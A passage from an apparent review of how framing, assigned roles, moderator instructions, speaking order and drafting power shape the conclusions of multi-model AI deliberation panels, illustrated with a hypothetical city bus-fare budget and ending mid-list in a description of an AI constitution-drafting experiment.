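*Same Probabilities, Different Advice* (2026) compares advice on high-stakes decisions when the prompt states the same probability as a gain or as a loss, for example as a 90% chance of success or a 10% chance of failure. The recommendation changed in 2,153 of 6,644 cases (32.41%), far more often than when a model answered the same wording twice. Nearly all the changes were to or from "uncertain", and at most about 40 were between yes and no. When the wording changed from gain to loss, 1,301 answers went from uncertain to no and 681 went from yes to uncertain. An organiser who counts only yes votes would therefore miss the 1,301 changes from uncertain to no.

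The wording of a default can affect whether models follow it. A panel's default might be that current fares stay in place unless the participants agree on a change, and the organiser can present this as something they may accept or something they should follow. *Prompt framing governs LLM default following in collective-action* (2026) tested this difference in two games where individual choices affect a group. Models followed the default less when it was worded as a permission and more when it was worded as an instruction. The wording had a stronger effect than the choice of model, and a trivial rewording could make a model that had resisted the default defer to it.

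### Whether discussion corrects the wording

*Single LLM Debate, MoLaCE* (2025) argues that several models debating will not notice a slanted question that a single model would miss. All the participants read the same question, so they resolve its ambiguities in the same direction, and their debate produces more of the same reasoning without any real counter-evidence.

Voting can enlarge the slant even if nobody discusses anything. If each of three participants independently says yes with probability $p$, the majority says yes with probability

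$$M_3(p) = 3p^2 - 2p^3.$$

Suppose a rewording raises $p$ from 0.50 to 0.65. The probability that a majority of three models says yes then rises from 0.50 to 0.72, so a 15-point effect in single models becomes a 22-point effect in the panel. With nine participants it becomes 33 points. Voting shrinks the effect when the models already lean heavily one way. A rewording that raises $p$ from 0.80 to 0.90 raises the probability for a majority of three only from 0.90 to 0.97. For small changes in $p$, a three-way vote enlarges the effect when $p$ is between about 0.21 and 0.79, where contested questions such as the one about buses probably fall.

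In *Judging with Many Minds*, Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2025) studied what debate adds. They had one model judge which of two answers to a prompt was better. Over three rounds, a second model criticised the verdict and the judge could revise it. They repeated the procedure with an altered prompt and recorded how often the final verdict stayed the same.

One alteration was almost purely a change in framing, because it only told the models to reason through the task before assessing the two answers. When DeepSeek-V3 judged alone, this instruction changed 11.7% of its verdicts on MT-Bench, a set of chat questions. When a second copy of DeepSeek-V3 acted as critic, the share was 24.2% after one round and 28.3% after three. The share of changed verdicts rose after the first round in all nine pairings of judge and critic, on both of the study's datasets.

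Another alteration added a statement that most people preferred one of the answers, which introduced a new claim as well as new wording. The results were less uniform. On MT-Bench, the statement changed 25.4% of GPT-4o-mini's verdicts when the model judged alone and 33.3% after one round of debate against a copy of itself. With Llama 3.3 70B as the critic, it changed 24.0% after three rounds, slightly less than when GPT-4o-mini judged alone.

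Ma and colleagues conclude that debate amplifies bias, but some of the extra changes in verdict may have nothing to do with the wording. They encouraged the critic to disagree with the judge, which would make verdicts change more often under any prompt, and their measure doesn't account for how often two runs of the same prompt end differently. Without debate, when another model read several independent verdicts and made the final decision, consistency typically stayed within 2% of the single-model level.

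Interaction can also change the direction of a bias. In *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems* (2025), groups of 24 agents had to settle on a shared word. Some groups strengthened their members' initial preference, some developed a preference where their members had none, and some settled on the word their members had initially disfavoured. The agents' goal was to match each other, so reversals may be rarer in a panel that argues about the merits. Still, an organiser can't safely use models' individual responses to a rewording to predict how a panel of them will respond.

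None of these experiments tested a panel of different models on a reworded open question. Their results give little reason to expect that discussion will remove a slant, and some reason to fear that it will increase it.

### Roles

Doske (2026) makes a much bolder claim about roles in a single-author preprint, *Emergent Collaborative Deliberation in Multi-Model AI Systems*. The preprint presents the Consilium Protocol, which assigns each model an engineered persona and treats disagreement between models as information instead of error. From 1,478 sessions on 32 topics, Doske concludes that the persona, not the underlying model, determines how a participant handles evidence and argument. If this were true, an organiser could ignore the choice of models and work on the role descriptions.

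In support of the claim, the abstract reports that free models, costing 0.0002 US dollars per batch, produced "comparable analytical output" to frontier models costing 10.69 dollars. This suggests that swapping the models made little difference to whatever Doske measured. It does not show that swapping the personas made a large difference, because both effects could be small or the measure could be too coarse to detect either.

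Doske also assigned models to personas at random and found that results varied by only 2.2% (standard deviation) between runs. Random assignment is the right way to separate the two influences, but this number can't do it. Suppose each participant's score, such as how often it challenges a claim, is the sum of a general level, a persona effect and a model effect:

$$y = \mu + a_{\text{persona}} + b_{\text{model}}.$$

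If every run uses the same models and the same personas, the panel's average is

$$\bar{y} = \mu + \bar{a} + \bar{b},$$

however the organiser pairs them. P might challenge claims three times as often as R, and swapping their roles would leave the average exactly where it was. Stable results across random assignments are therefore compatible with large differences between models. The claim needs individual scores for every combination of model and persona, so that one can compare how much of the variation follows each. The entire set of sessions cost 217 dollars and the protocol is open, so somebody could run that test cheaply.

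Another finding in the same preprint is in some tension with the claim. The models challenged statements that AI is dangerous more vigorously than statements that the risk is overstated, a difference of 11.6%. Doske attributes this to their alignment training, which is part of the model rather than the persona. Both findings could hold if all the models share the same habits, but then the claim would be supported only for similar models, which is a narrower result than showing that the choice of model doesn't matter.

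Other experiments suggest that both the persona and the model matter. *MafiaPersona*, a benchmark built on a game of deception, gave the same personas to models from five developers. A highly neurotic persona made all five more nervous, by 1.80 to 4.07 standard deviations depending on the model. Less theatrical roles may be harder to detect. Two methods of identifying which persona a model was playing agreed 26.7% of the time, against 20% by chance.

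*12 Angry AI Agents* (2026) has models play the twelve jurors from a well-known film. It concludes that how closely the deliberation resembles human persuasion tracks a model's flexibility, not its capability. Because the twelve personas are fixed, this difference must come from the models.

A model's own knowledge can also override its assigned role. *Language-model groups overstate consensus when replaying human deliberation on a reasoning task* (2026) describes agents that were given starting beliefs so that they could replay discussions between people. In one setting, individual accuracy rose from 11% to 85% during the discussion, which the paper attributes partly to the models drawing on their own competence despite the persona. An organiser who casts R as a taxpayer opposed to free buses may find that R stops opposing them after a round or two. R may have responded to a good argument,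 or it may have returned to the answer it would have given without the role. To help tell which happened, the organiser needs R's independent answer without the role.

### The moderator's instructions

*The Social Laboratory* (Reza, 2025) reports two experiments in which two copies of one model debated under a moderator. The topics came from Change My View, an online forum where people invite others to argue against their opinions.

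The first experiment used Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, a small open-weight model, on 362 topics. One debater was an evidence-driven analyst whose incentive was truth, and the other was a values-focused ethicist whose incentive was persuasion. The moderator was neutral. Reza measured agreement by turning the final stances into embeddings $u$ and $v$ and calculating their cosine similarity:

$$\text{convergence} = \frac{u \cdot v}{\lVert u \rVert\,\lVert v \rVert}.$$

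The average was 0.880 after three rounds and 0.892 after seven, and the arguments became less varied as the debate continued. Reza interprets this as a natural tendency to seek consensus, since nobody had told the debaters to agree.

A score of 0.88 shows that the two final texts are similar, but they could still recommend different things. For example, "The city should make its buses free" and "The city should not make its buses free" may have close embeddings because they share a topic and nearly all their words. Separately written answers to one prompt can also score this high, so Reza's figure would be easier to interpret if compared with the similarity of stances that the two copies wrote without any debate.

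The case studies show that a debate can score high on agreement even when it ends in polarisation. A debate about abolishing the US airport security agency, which Reza presents as ideal consensus, scored 0.715 after its first round and 1.000 after its third. A debate about film critics, which Reza presents as polarisation, ended at 0.770, above the first debate's score after one round. The gain of 0.012 from four additional rounds is small by comparison, about a seventh of the standard deviation between topics. Reza also found no significant difference between contentious and less contentious topics, but the test compared the spread of scores and would not detect a difference in their average.

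The second experiment changed the moderator. Two copies of gpt-oss-20B, an open-weight model from OpenAI, played contrarians who wanted to persuade, in five-round debates on 100 topics. With a neutral moderator, a significant number of debates ended with scores between 0.3 and 0.7. With a moderator acting as a "Consensus Builder", fewer debates scored below 0.7 and most scores were between 0.8 and 0.95. The debaters and the number of rounds stayed the same, so this is reasonable evidence that the moderator's instructions affected agreement. Reza shows the two distributions but gives no average scores, so the size of the shift is hard to judge. The two experiments also differ in model, personas and length, so the gap between the contrarians and the earlier debaters can't be attributed to any one of these differences.

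The debaters reported an average confidence of about 0.78 under either moderator. Reza infers that the moderator structured the conversation without changing the debaters' reasoning, but acknowledges that such self-reports are weak evidence about internal states. The scores don't show which debater gave way. A moderator told to build consensus might do so by finding a real compromise or by steering one side into silence.

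*Narration-of-Thought* (Cooper and Velásquez, 2026) shows how much the rate of agreement can change when the moderator's mandate and the answer options are changed together. Three participants argued over an ethical dilemma as the decision-maker, the person most affected and a third party. GPT-5.4 nano and GPT-4o played these roles in separate sets of debates, and GPT-4o-mini moderated.

| What the participants could do | What the moderator did | Full consensus |
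|---|---|---|
| Choose from a fixed list of actions | No synthesis | 6% |
| Propose new actions | Could point out a possible synthesis | 9% |
| Accept, accept with changes, or reject | Presented a synthesis | 0% |
| Accept or reject | Presented a second proposal that addressed the requested changes | 95% |

The third row shows no consensus because each participant wanted a different change to the synthesis, which the organiser's definition did not count as agreement. No participant rejected the synthesis outright. In the fourth row, the moderator had answered the objections, but the participants could also no longer ask for more changes. Cooper and Velásquez read the jump to 95% as evidence that participants revise their positions when a proposal meets their concerns, but some of the jump may come from removing the option to ask for changes. Putting the first synthesis to an accept-or-reject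 vote would show how much.

The full-consensus rate also depends on which debates are counted. Of 100 debates, 82 produced a synthesis and went to the final vote, and 78 of those votes ended in full consensus. That is 95% of the debates that reached the final vote, but 78% of all 100. Replacing the moderator with Claude Sonnet 4.6 changed the result by no more than chance would explain, so the procedure probably mattered more than the model running it.

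A moderator can also shape a conclusion without proposing anything. *Reasoning Jury* (2026), a protocol in which several models assess another model's reasoning, restricts its moderator to managing turns, pointing out disagreements and detecting convergence. The moderator sees the jurors' discussion but never the reasoning under assessment. The designers argue that if it did, it would form opinions about the material and become a covert extra juror, able to suppress dissent by never calling on the jurors who disagree. The protocol also makes every juror speak at least once per round. A moderator could hardly avoid forming a view from the bus question alone, so in that case the speaking rule would limit its influence more than hiding the reasoning would.

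*Literature Review Of Multi-Agent Debate For Problem-Solving* (2025) cites a 2024 experiment in which moderately strong instructions for debaters to disagree worked best.

### Choosing the words and testing them

Neutral wording is the easiest precaution, since it takes editing time but no extra model calls. It works best when there is a standard way to remove the slant. In *Same Probabilities, Different Advice*, rewriting the probabilities in one fixed form cut the rate of changed recommendations from 34.20% to 6.68%. An organiser can do something similar by stating both sides of a number, such as "of 600 people, 200 will live and 400 will die". No such formula exists for deciding whether the bus question should be about fares or about budgets. A wording that seems neutral to the organiser may also be slanted, and the results won't show it because there is no other wording to compare them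 with.

Researchers can test for a framing effect by running several wordings in parallel. *Information Access and Gain-Loss Framing in Six Large Language Models* (2026) offers a useful template. It tested the models on each scenario in the original wording, two paraphrases and a mirrored version, and set a threshold of 10 percentage points in a written plan. For a panel, the paraphrases show how much the conclusion changes when the wording changes but the emphasis doesn't, and repeated runs of one wording show how much it changes when the wording stays the same. A difference between emphases indicates a framing effect if it is larger than both.

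The stored independent answers then show where the effect grew. In this invented example, three models answer a yes-or-no version of the bus question under two wordings:

| | Yes under wording 1 | Yes under wording 2 | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent answers | 40% | 60% | 20 points |
| Majority of the independent answers | 35% | 65% | 30 points |
| Panel after discussion | 30% | 75% | 45 points |

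Counting votes adds 10 points to the effect, and discussion adds another 15. Without the middle row, the organiser would attribute all 25 points to discussion. If the difference in the last row were 10 points instead, discussion would have offset part of the slant.

A run with three independent answers, three revisions and one draft takes seven model calls, so comparing two wordings with ten runs each takes 140. Ten runs per wording are enough to find an effect of 45 points but far too few to check a 10-point threshold. If each conclusion appears about half the time, estimating the difference to within 10 points either way takes around 190 runs per wording. An organiser with many questions can spread the runs across them, but then learns about the average effect and not the effect on the question about buses. Giving each participant in a panel a different wording takes fewer calls, but it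 mixes up the effect of the wording with the effect of the model that received it.

When different wordings lead to different conclusions, the organiser should report each conclusion with the wording that produced it. For example, "The panel favours free travel when asked about fares and more frequent buses when asked about spending" gives the city more information than an average of the two.

Assigning roles by lot keeps the organiser from giving the strongest role to a favourite model. It also means the organiser can't match roles to models' strengths, and three models need at least three runs for each to play every role once. The result depends on the role if the panel keeps adopting the transport planner's view whichever model plays the planner, and on the model if the panel keeps adopting model Q's view whatever role Q has. Averages over the whole panel can hide both patterns, so the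 organiser has to record the outcome for each participant. The organiser also has to include some runs without roles to see what the models conclude when they have none.

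## Who speaks first and who sees whose answer

Two panels can have the same models, question and instructions and still differ in what each model has read by the time it answers. If $x$ is the bus question and $f$ turns what a model reads into an answer, the first round of a debate in the order P, Q, R is

$$b_P = f_P(x), \qquad b_Q = f_Q(x, b_P), \qquad b_R = f_R(x, b_P, b_Q).$$

Only $b_P$ is an independent answer. Suppose R, answering alone, would have proposed free travel for low-income residents, but supports free buses for everyone after reading P's case for them. R's own proposal then never enters the debate, so the others can't adopt or criticise it, and a reader of the transcript can't tell that R would have made it. If R had spoken first, P and Q would have had to respond to it.

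### A strong model speaking first or last

Xu and colleagues measured how much speaking order matters in panels made up of two copies of a weaker model and one stronger model. The weaker model was GPT-4o mini, Llama 4 Scout, Mistral Small, Ministral 14B or Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, and the stronger one was Gemini 2.5 Flash or Gemini 3 Flash, which makes ten pairings. Each panel answered 798 multiple-choice questions from three academic benchmarks and AQuA-RAT, a set of algebra word problems. The models spoke in a fixed order for four rounds, reading everything written so far, and the majority answer in the last round became the panel's answer. The stronger model spoke after both weaker copies in one version and before them in the other.

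| Benchmark | Strong model's influence share, speaking last | Speaking first | Panel's accuracy, strong model last | Strong model first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SuperGPQA | 45.23% | 81.06% | 49.30% | 53.95% |
| GPQA Diamond | 53.63% | 74.75% | 58.59% | 60.71% |
| MMLU-Pro | 63.15% | 82.21% | 73.90% | 75.00% |
| AQuA-RAT | 73.32% | 81.35% | 83.95% | 85.45% |
| Average | 58.83% | 79.84% | 66.43% | 68.78% |

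On average, the strong model won 79.84% of settled disagreements with the weak copies when it spoke first and 58.83% when it spoke last. Accuracy changed much less, by 2.34 percentage points.

The strong model's share of influence was higher when it spoke first in all 40 combinations of pairing and benchmark. In the most extreme case, Gemini 2.5 Flash against two copies of Flash-Lite on SuperGPQA, its share was 21.95% when it spoke last and 80.49% when it spoke first. Accuracy was higher with the strong model first in 30 of the 40 combinations, lower in eight and the same in two.

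Order mattered most on the benchmark where the panels did worst and least on the one where they did best. It also mattered more when the models were closer in ability. Working alone, the strong models scored 62.32% on average and the weak ones 41.29%, a gap of about 21 points. Xu and colleagues estimate that the order effect on influence grows by about 0.39 points for each point the gap shrinks. Extending that line to two equally able models gives an effect of about 29 points. This extrapolation shouldn't be taken as a forecast, but anyone who picks three leading models of similar ability has no reason to expect a smaller order effect than these panels had.

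Xu and colleagues call this a first-speaker bias, though their design doesn't isolate the advantage of speaking first. When the strong model spoke last, it followed two copies of the same model, which probably agreed most of the time. The experiment never placed the strong model in the middle or used three different models, so part of the 21 points could come from facing two matching answers. Both strong models also belong to Google's Flash series, and other strong models may be less likely to change their answers.

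In one of the published transcripts, the question was how engineers choose the dimensions of a machine key, a small piece of metal that locks a wheel to a shaft. Working alone, Gemini 2.5 Flash correctly chose the diameter of the shaft. When it answered after two copies of Flash-Lite that had chosen the thickness of the key, it also chose the thickness and never proposed the shaft diameter. All three models kept the wrong answer to the end.

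### Telling the last speaker to resist

Xu and colleagues then kept the strong model last and tried to restore its influence with prompts that varied agreeableness, one of the five traits in a standard model of human personality. The low-agreeableness prompt told a model to challenge flaws in the others' reasoning and to resist changing its answer without strong counter-evidence. The high-agreeableness prompt told it to accommodate the others and lean towards compromise.

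| Order and instructions | Strong model's influence share | Panel's accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Strong last, no prompt | 58.8% | 66.4% |
| Strong last and told to accommodate | 47.8% | 61.3% |
| Strong last and told to resist | 68.4% | 68.1% |
| Strong last, weak copies told to accommodate | 62.6% | 66.4% |
| Strong last, weak copies told to resist | 54.0% | 64.0% |
| Strong last and told to resist, weak copies told to accommodate | 71.4% | 67.2% |
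| Strong first, no prompt | 79.8% | 68.8% |

Telling the strong model to resist raised its influence share by 9.55 points and the panel's accuracy by 1.64 points. On the machine-key question, Gemini 2.5 Flash now kept its answer and criticised the other two, and both copies of Flash-Lite switched to the shaft diameter in the second round. Telling the strong model to accommodate had the opposite effect, and the panel then did slightly worse than the strong model alone.

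The explicit instruction to resist probably caused most of the effect. In a check with GPT-4o mini and Gemini 3 Flash, a shorter prompt named the trait and left the model to interpret it. The strong model's influence share was 82.71% with low agreeableness and 78.56% with high, a difference of about 4 points, compared with about 17 points for the same pair under the full prompts. An organiser who wants a model to keep its position would therefore do better to tell it so explicitly than to assign it a temperament.

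Prompts for high or low extraversion mostly changed how much the models wrote. The side that received either prompt lost 3 to 4 points of influence. No run used a neutral personality prompt, so these losses could come from having a personality prompt at all.

### Why more influence did not always add accuracy

The strong model gained another 3 points of influence when the weak copies also had to accommodate it, but accuracy fell from 68.08% to 67.23%. To see how more influence can lower accuracy, suppose the two sides disagree on 100 questions, of which the strong model is right on 55, the weak one on 20, and neither on 25. If the strong model wins all but the 20 that the weak model has right, its influence share is 80% and the panel gets 75 right. Any further influence has to come from those 20 questions, so if the strong model wins all 100, the panel gets only 55 right.

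The real panels did gain from the exchange, scoring 4 points higher than the strong model alone even with the strong model last and no prompts. Xu and colleagues suggest that highly agreeable weak copies suppress such useful contributions. That is plausible, but they don't report how often those copies gave up a correct answer, or whether the drop of 0.85 points is larger than chance would explain. Their explanation also fits the run in which only the weak copies had to accommodate, where influence rose by 3.76 points but accuracy didn't improve.

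The panels where the strong model spoke first had both the highest influence share and the highest accuracy, so there is no general ceiling on useful influence at about 70%. The weak copies in those panels were not told to give way, so they could still object when they had a reason to. For an organiser with an answer key and a clearly better model, letting that model speak first worked slightly better than prompting it to resist, and it needs no extra text.

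### Where an answer appears in the text

Speaking first helps when models take turns in a debate, but other experiments found an advantage in coming last. In *Key Decision-Makers in Multi-Agent Debates*, Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2025) had copies of one model debate simultaneously and changed only the order in which the other copies' answers appeared in each prompt.

One arrangement, called "Truth Last", uses the answer key to put the correct answers at the end. With ten copies of Qwen2.5-7B, a small open-weight model from 2024, this raised accuracy on logical deduction puzzles from 70.4% to 81.8%. Across nine models, the gains ranged from zero to more than 20 percentage points, and the most capable models usually gained little. Lack of room for improvement can't fully explain this, because Qwen-plus rose only from 65.2% to 69.6% on questions about geometric shapes, while a 7-billion-parameter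 version of DeepSeek-R1 rose from the same 65.2% to 89.6%. The paper describes the reverse arrangement as better in one sentence, but its figures and stated conclusions all favour putting correct answers last.

In a second test, Zhang and colleagues collected 40 correct and 40 incorrect answers to a puzzle about the ages of seven vehicles, more answers than an ordinary panel would have. Qwen2.5-7B never solved the puzzle when it read the correct answers first and the incorrect ones last, but solved it 94% of the time when the order was reversed. Nine incorrect answers at the end were enough to cut accuracy to 48%, even though 40 correct answers came before them.

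The same test also covers numbers closer to those of a real panel. Here the answers alternated, starting with a correct one:

| Answers the model read, in order | Accuracy on the vehicle puzzle | Accuracy on a similar puzzle about fruit prices |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 100% | 96% |
| Correct, incorrect | 6% | 78% |
| Correct, incorrect, correct | 94% | 100% |
| Correct, incorrect, correct, incorrect | 4% | 60% |

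Zhang and colleagues tested the effect of answer position on three puzzles, using two small Qwen models. On the vehicle puzzle, the model almost always followed the last answer it read. The effect was much weaker on the fruit puzzle, so the influence of position varies even for one model on one type of task. The results show that position can decide an outcome, but three puzzles and two small models are a poor guide to how often it does so in newer models.

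Grouping similar answers also produced more agreement. Stance entropy, which measures how widely positions are spread, was lowest when the correct answers were grouped at the end. In some runs, grouping them at the beginning also gave lower entropy than shuffling, although accuracy was no better. An organiser who lists the free-fares proposals and then the frequency proposals may therefore get a more united panel without any new argument.

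### Why both results can be true

Zhang and colleagues moved finished answers around. If $a_1, \dots, a_n$ are the answers that a model reads and $\pi$ is their order, its revised answer is

$$a' = f\big(x, a_{\pi(1)}, a_{\pi(2)}, \dots, a_{\pi(n)}\big).$$

Changing $\pi$ rearranges the same texts, whereas changing the order in a turn-based debate leads the models to write different texts, because each one reads different messages before it writes. On the machine-key question, none of the models had written down the correct answer when Gemini 2.5 Flash spoke last, so that answer could not benefit from coming last in the prompt.

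Both effects can operate in the same debate. When the strong model speaks last in the first round, its message is the newest text the weak copies read as the second round starts. If those copies give more weight to later text, speaking last helps whatever answer the strong model gave, even one it had just taken from them. The 21 points that Xu and colleagues measured combine both effects.

An organiser can use stored messages to separate the effect of message order from the effect of what the models had read before writing. After a first round in turns, each model answers twice more from the same messages, once with them in their original order and once in reverse. Any difference beyond ordinary run-to-run variation comes from the order. The organiser then repeats the second round, replacing the first-round messages with independent answers in the same positions. Comparing the results shows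 how much depends on what the models had read before writing their first-round messages.

Zhang and colleagues also propose a method for when the correct answer is unknown, which puts the answer that agrees with the most others last, assuming that agreement is a sign of correctness. This raised the debate's accuracy in most of their tests, usually by a few points, but a plain vote among independent answers sometimes did better. On the bus question, the method would give the most popular proposal the most prominent place, making the panel look more united than the models' independent answers were.

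### Moral dilemmas with no answer key

In the experiments on multiple-choice questions, one order was better because it produced more correct answers. In *Deliberative Dynamics and Value Alignment in LLM Debates* (2025; later version titled *Interaction Protocol Shapes Moral Judgment in Multi-Agent Debate*), Sachdeva and van Nuenen studied order on questions with no answer key. They chose the 1,000 posts with the most disagreement among commenters from "Am I the Asshole", a Reddit community where people describe a personal conflict and ask who was in the wrong. The models chose one of five verdicts: the writer is at fault, the other side is, both are, neither is, or there is too little information.

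The participants were GPT-4.1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash, which have since been replaced by newer models. They debated in pairs, either simultaneously or in turns, for up to four rounds. They were instructed to prioritize the correct verdict and not to change position merely to reach consensus.

In the simultaneous debates, GPT-4.1 hardly ever changed its verdict:

| Pair | GPT-4.1 flipped | Claude 3.7 Sonnet flipped | Gemini 2.0 Flash flipped |
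|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 and Claude | 3.1% | 28.2% | – |
| GPT-4.1 and Gemini | 0.6% | – | 41.2% |
| Claude and Gemini | – | 34.1% | 33.3% |

These percentages cover all 1,000 dilemmas, including those on which the models agreed from the start. GPT-4.1 and Gemini disagreed at first on 464 dilemmas. Gemini changed its verdict on 412 of them, and GPT-4.1 on six.

The other model may not have caused all of these flips. The study includes three solo runs per model, but none in which a model reconsidered its verdict alone under the debate instructions. Gemini's verdicts did change with the set-up. It cleared the writer of blame in about 27% of cases when working alone and about 51% when it expected a debate but had not yet read another verdict. Independent answers collected without the debate instructions would therefore have been a misleading baseline for Gemini.

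GPT-4.1 seemed far less resistant to another model's verdict when the models took turns than when they answered simultaneously. When Claude spoke first and GPT-4.1 second, nearly 90% of debates ended in agreement after one round. In the simultaneous debates, where neither model had seen the other's verdict, they agreed after one round on 66.1% of dilemmas. GPT-4.1 must therefore have adopted many of Claude's verdicts that it wouldn't have reached alone. When GPT-4.1 spoke first, only about 40% of debates ended after one round. Claude thus disagreed with GPT-4.1 more often after reading its verdict than when answering independently, so reading another model's answer doesn't always make a model more likely to agree with it.

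Sachdeva and van Nuenen combined all these debates in one statistical model. Leaving out its terms for each dilemma and for each model's general preferences, the score of a verdict $v$ for model $m$ rises with

$$\alpha_m \cdot \mathbb{1}[v = \text{own last verdict}] \;+\; \gamma^{\text{prev}}_m\, n^{\text{prev}}_v \;+\; \gamma^{\text{within}}_m\, n^{\text{within}}_v.$$

The number $\alpha_m$ measures how strongly a model repeats itself. The two counts $n_v$ are how often other models gave verdict $v$ in earlier rounds and earlier in the same round. The table expresses each fitted number as the factor by which it multiplies the odds of the verdict:

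| Model | Own last verdict | Each matching verdict from an earlier round | Each matching verdict from earlier in the same round |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 8.27 | 1.29 | 8.68 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 4.49 | 1.47 | 1.05 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 2.83 | 1.01 | 5.21 |

Suppose each model would give a certain verdict 30% of the time if it spoke first. After one earlier speaker gives that verdict, the fitted probability rises to 79% for GPT-4.1 and 69% for Gemini, but only to 31% for Claude.

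The factors of 8.27 and 8.68 help explain how GPT-4.1 could be both the model most likely to keep its own verdict and the one most easily swayed. In a simultaneous debate, it has already written a verdict before it reads another, but when it speaks second in a turn-based debate, it has no earlier verdict to repeat. The experiment by Laustsen and colleagues supports this explanation, since Qwen 2.5 was much easier to sway when the prompt left out its own first answer.

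When all three models debated, the verdict depended on the speaking order. With GPT-4.1 first and Claude third, more than 70% of debates ended by clearing the writer of blame, the verdict GPT-4.1 favoured. This effect disappeared when Claude spoke second and Gemini third. The opening speaker therefore had a lot of influence, but the second speaker could remove most of it. Virtually all the three-way debates reached consensus, so consensus could not be used to detect the effect of speaking order.

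If the panel clears the writer when GPT-4.1 speaks first and blames the writer when Claude does, the organiser has two conclusions from the same three models and no factual basis for choosing between them. Sachdeva and van Nuenen ran each experiment only once, with the usual randomness in the models' wording. Patterns across 1,000 dilemmas are probably sound, but a different verdict on a single dilemma might be due to chance rather than speaking order.

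They also reran the simultaneous debates with instructions that gave consensus more weight. GPT-4.1 then changed its verdict about five times as often when debating Claude and eighteen times as often when debating Gemini. The share of debates that ended without agreement fell from 17.4% to 7.3% for GPT-4.1 and Gemini, but rose slightly for Claude and Gemini, from 11.5% to 12.9%. Models that write at the same time can swap positions, each adopting the verdict the other has just abandoned.

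### Choosing an order and testing it

If all the models write their first answers at the same time, no proposal is lost before anyone has read it. The organiser can still hold the rest of the debate in turns, as long as every model sees all the first answers, including its own. This adds little work, since each model has to write a first answer anyway. But simultaneous first answers favour models that rarely change an answer once they have written it. Among the models in the moral-dilemma study, GPT-4.1 would have benefited most.

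The answers then need an order in each prompt. Software that always lists P, Q and R, leaving out the reader's own answer, puts R's answer last for both P and Q, and Q's answer last for R. P's answer is never last. A rotation removes this imbalance without any extra calls:

| Reader | Reads first | Reads last |
|---|---|---|
| P | Q | R |
| Q | R | P |
| R | P | Q |

Shuffling the answers at random does the same on average over many questions. It helps much less on a single question, because the one order drawn may happen to favour R. The saved prompts then show whether the last answer tended to win.

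For a debate in turns, running more than one speaking order directly tests whether order affects the conclusion. Reversing P–Q–R to R–Q–P leaves Q in the middle. The rotation used for drafters (P–Q–R, Q–R–P and R–P–Q) lets each model speak first in one run and last in another. With four rounds, each run takes 12 model calls, so the three runs take 36. Running all six orders takes 72 calls, which is worth doing when the conclusion is important, since Claude's place immediately after GPT-4.1 made such a difference in the moral debates.

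Repeating the same order a few times shows how much the conclusion varies by chance. If every order leads to free travel for low-income residents, the organiser can report that the result didn't depend on who spoke first. If P's proposal wins only when P speaks first, the organiser should report that too, along with the number of runs. Letting the model with the best test scores speak first is defensible when the question has a correct answer, but on the bus question it would give that model's priorities an advantage that its scores don't justify.

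## Which model writes the text that the others endorse

A model that drafts the text has a stronger position than the last speaker in a debate round, because the other models can often only accept or reject the draft, while debaters can reply in the next round. Political scientists call this advantage proposal power. In 1978, Thomas Romer and Howard Rosenthal analysed it using the example of an official who proposes a public budget to voters, with a fixed fallback budget if they reject it. The official needs a budget that a majority prefers to the fallback, even if it isn't the one voters like best. The worse the fallback is for the voters, the more the official can get.

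### Proposal power in the bus panel

Suppose the three models mainly disagree about how much of the extra 20 million should go towards lower fares. Q favours more frequent service and would spend only 3 million on fares. R would spend 6 million, enough to make travel free for low-income residents, and P would spend 10 million as a first step towards free buses for everyone. If the panel approves no text, the city spends nothing on fares. Each model prefers amounts closer to its own and accepts any draft it ranks at least as high as no text.

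A model that prefers the amount $x$ accepts a draft $d$ when $d$ is no further from $x$ than 0 is:

$$|d - x| \le |0 - x|, \qquad \text{that is,} \qquad 0 \le d \le 2x.$$

Q therefore accepts up to 6 million, R up to 12 million and P up to 20 million. The final text depends on the drafter and the approval rule:

| Drafter | Majority approval | Unanimous approval | Free amendment |
|---|---|---|---|
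| Q (prefers 3 million) | 3 million | 3 million | 6 million |
| R (prefers 6 million) | 6 million | 6 million | 6 million |
| P (prefers 10 million) | 10 million | 6 million | 6 million |

Under majority approval, each drafter gets exactly the text it prefers. P's draft passes with R's vote, because R prefers 4 million more than its preferred amount to nothing at all. Q's draft passes unanimously, although the other two models preferred at least twice as much.

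Under unanimity, P has to lower its figure to 6 million, the most that Q will accept. With free amendment, any model can propose a different amount, and the majority chooses between that and the current text. Q and R would vote to lower 10 million to 6 million, and P and R would vote to raise 3 million to 6 million. Once the amount is 6 million, no majority would vote to change it.

The fallback matters as much as the approval rule. If the fallback is $s$ instead of 0, a model that prefers $x$, where $x > s$, accepts drafts from $s$ to $2x - s$. If the city already plans to spend 2 million on fares, Q accepts at most 4 million, which is then the most P can get under unanimity. The organiser should tell the models what happens after a rejection, because a model that expects a better draft in the next round has less reason to accept a poor one.

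### Where models may depart from the theory

Romer and Rosenthal assume that voters compare the proposal with the fallback. Language models may instead approve any text that looks reasonable, and then even a unanimity rule hardly restrains the drafter. If Q approves 10 million as readily as 6 million, P gets 10 million under every rule that forbids amendments. There is some reason to expect models to approve drafts this readily, since no participant in the ethical debates run by Cooper and Velásquez rejected the moderator's first synthesis outright.

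A drafter may also use less than its full power if, for example, its instructions are to merge the others' answers. It may then settle on 6 million when it could have had 10 million. The theory also assumes that preferences stay fixed, but R might come to prefer 8 million after reading P's arguments. A draft can also leave the amount unspecified. If it recommends "substantial fare relief", Q and P can both approve it while expecting different budgets.

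An organiser can check how selective the endorsers are before relying on their votes. Each model reads ten drafts, which recommend amounts from 2 million to 20 million in steps of 2 million, and chooses between each draft and no text. Every choice takes place in a fresh conversation. With three models and ten repetitions, this takes 300 short calls. If Q approves far fewer drafts above 6 million, Q behaves roughly as the theory assumes. If Q approves nearly everything, its vote offers little protection against a one-sided draft.

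### An AI constitution with a secretary as drafter

Ricaud and Galushko (2026), in *Can AI agents make law?*, had language models write constitutions for a hypothetical nation of AI agents living in a virtual world. Each session had five debaters: an idealist, a pragmatist, a libertarian, a communitarian and an expert on digital rights. Half of the sessions also included an authoritarian adversary called the Hegemon. A secretary with no position of its own organised the material, wrote the constitution and counted the votes.

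A session had five phases:

1. Each debater wrote three or four articles without seeing the others' proposals. The secretary pooled them, removed duplicates and hid the names.
2. The debaters reacted to the pool, and the secretary summarised where they agreed and disagreed.
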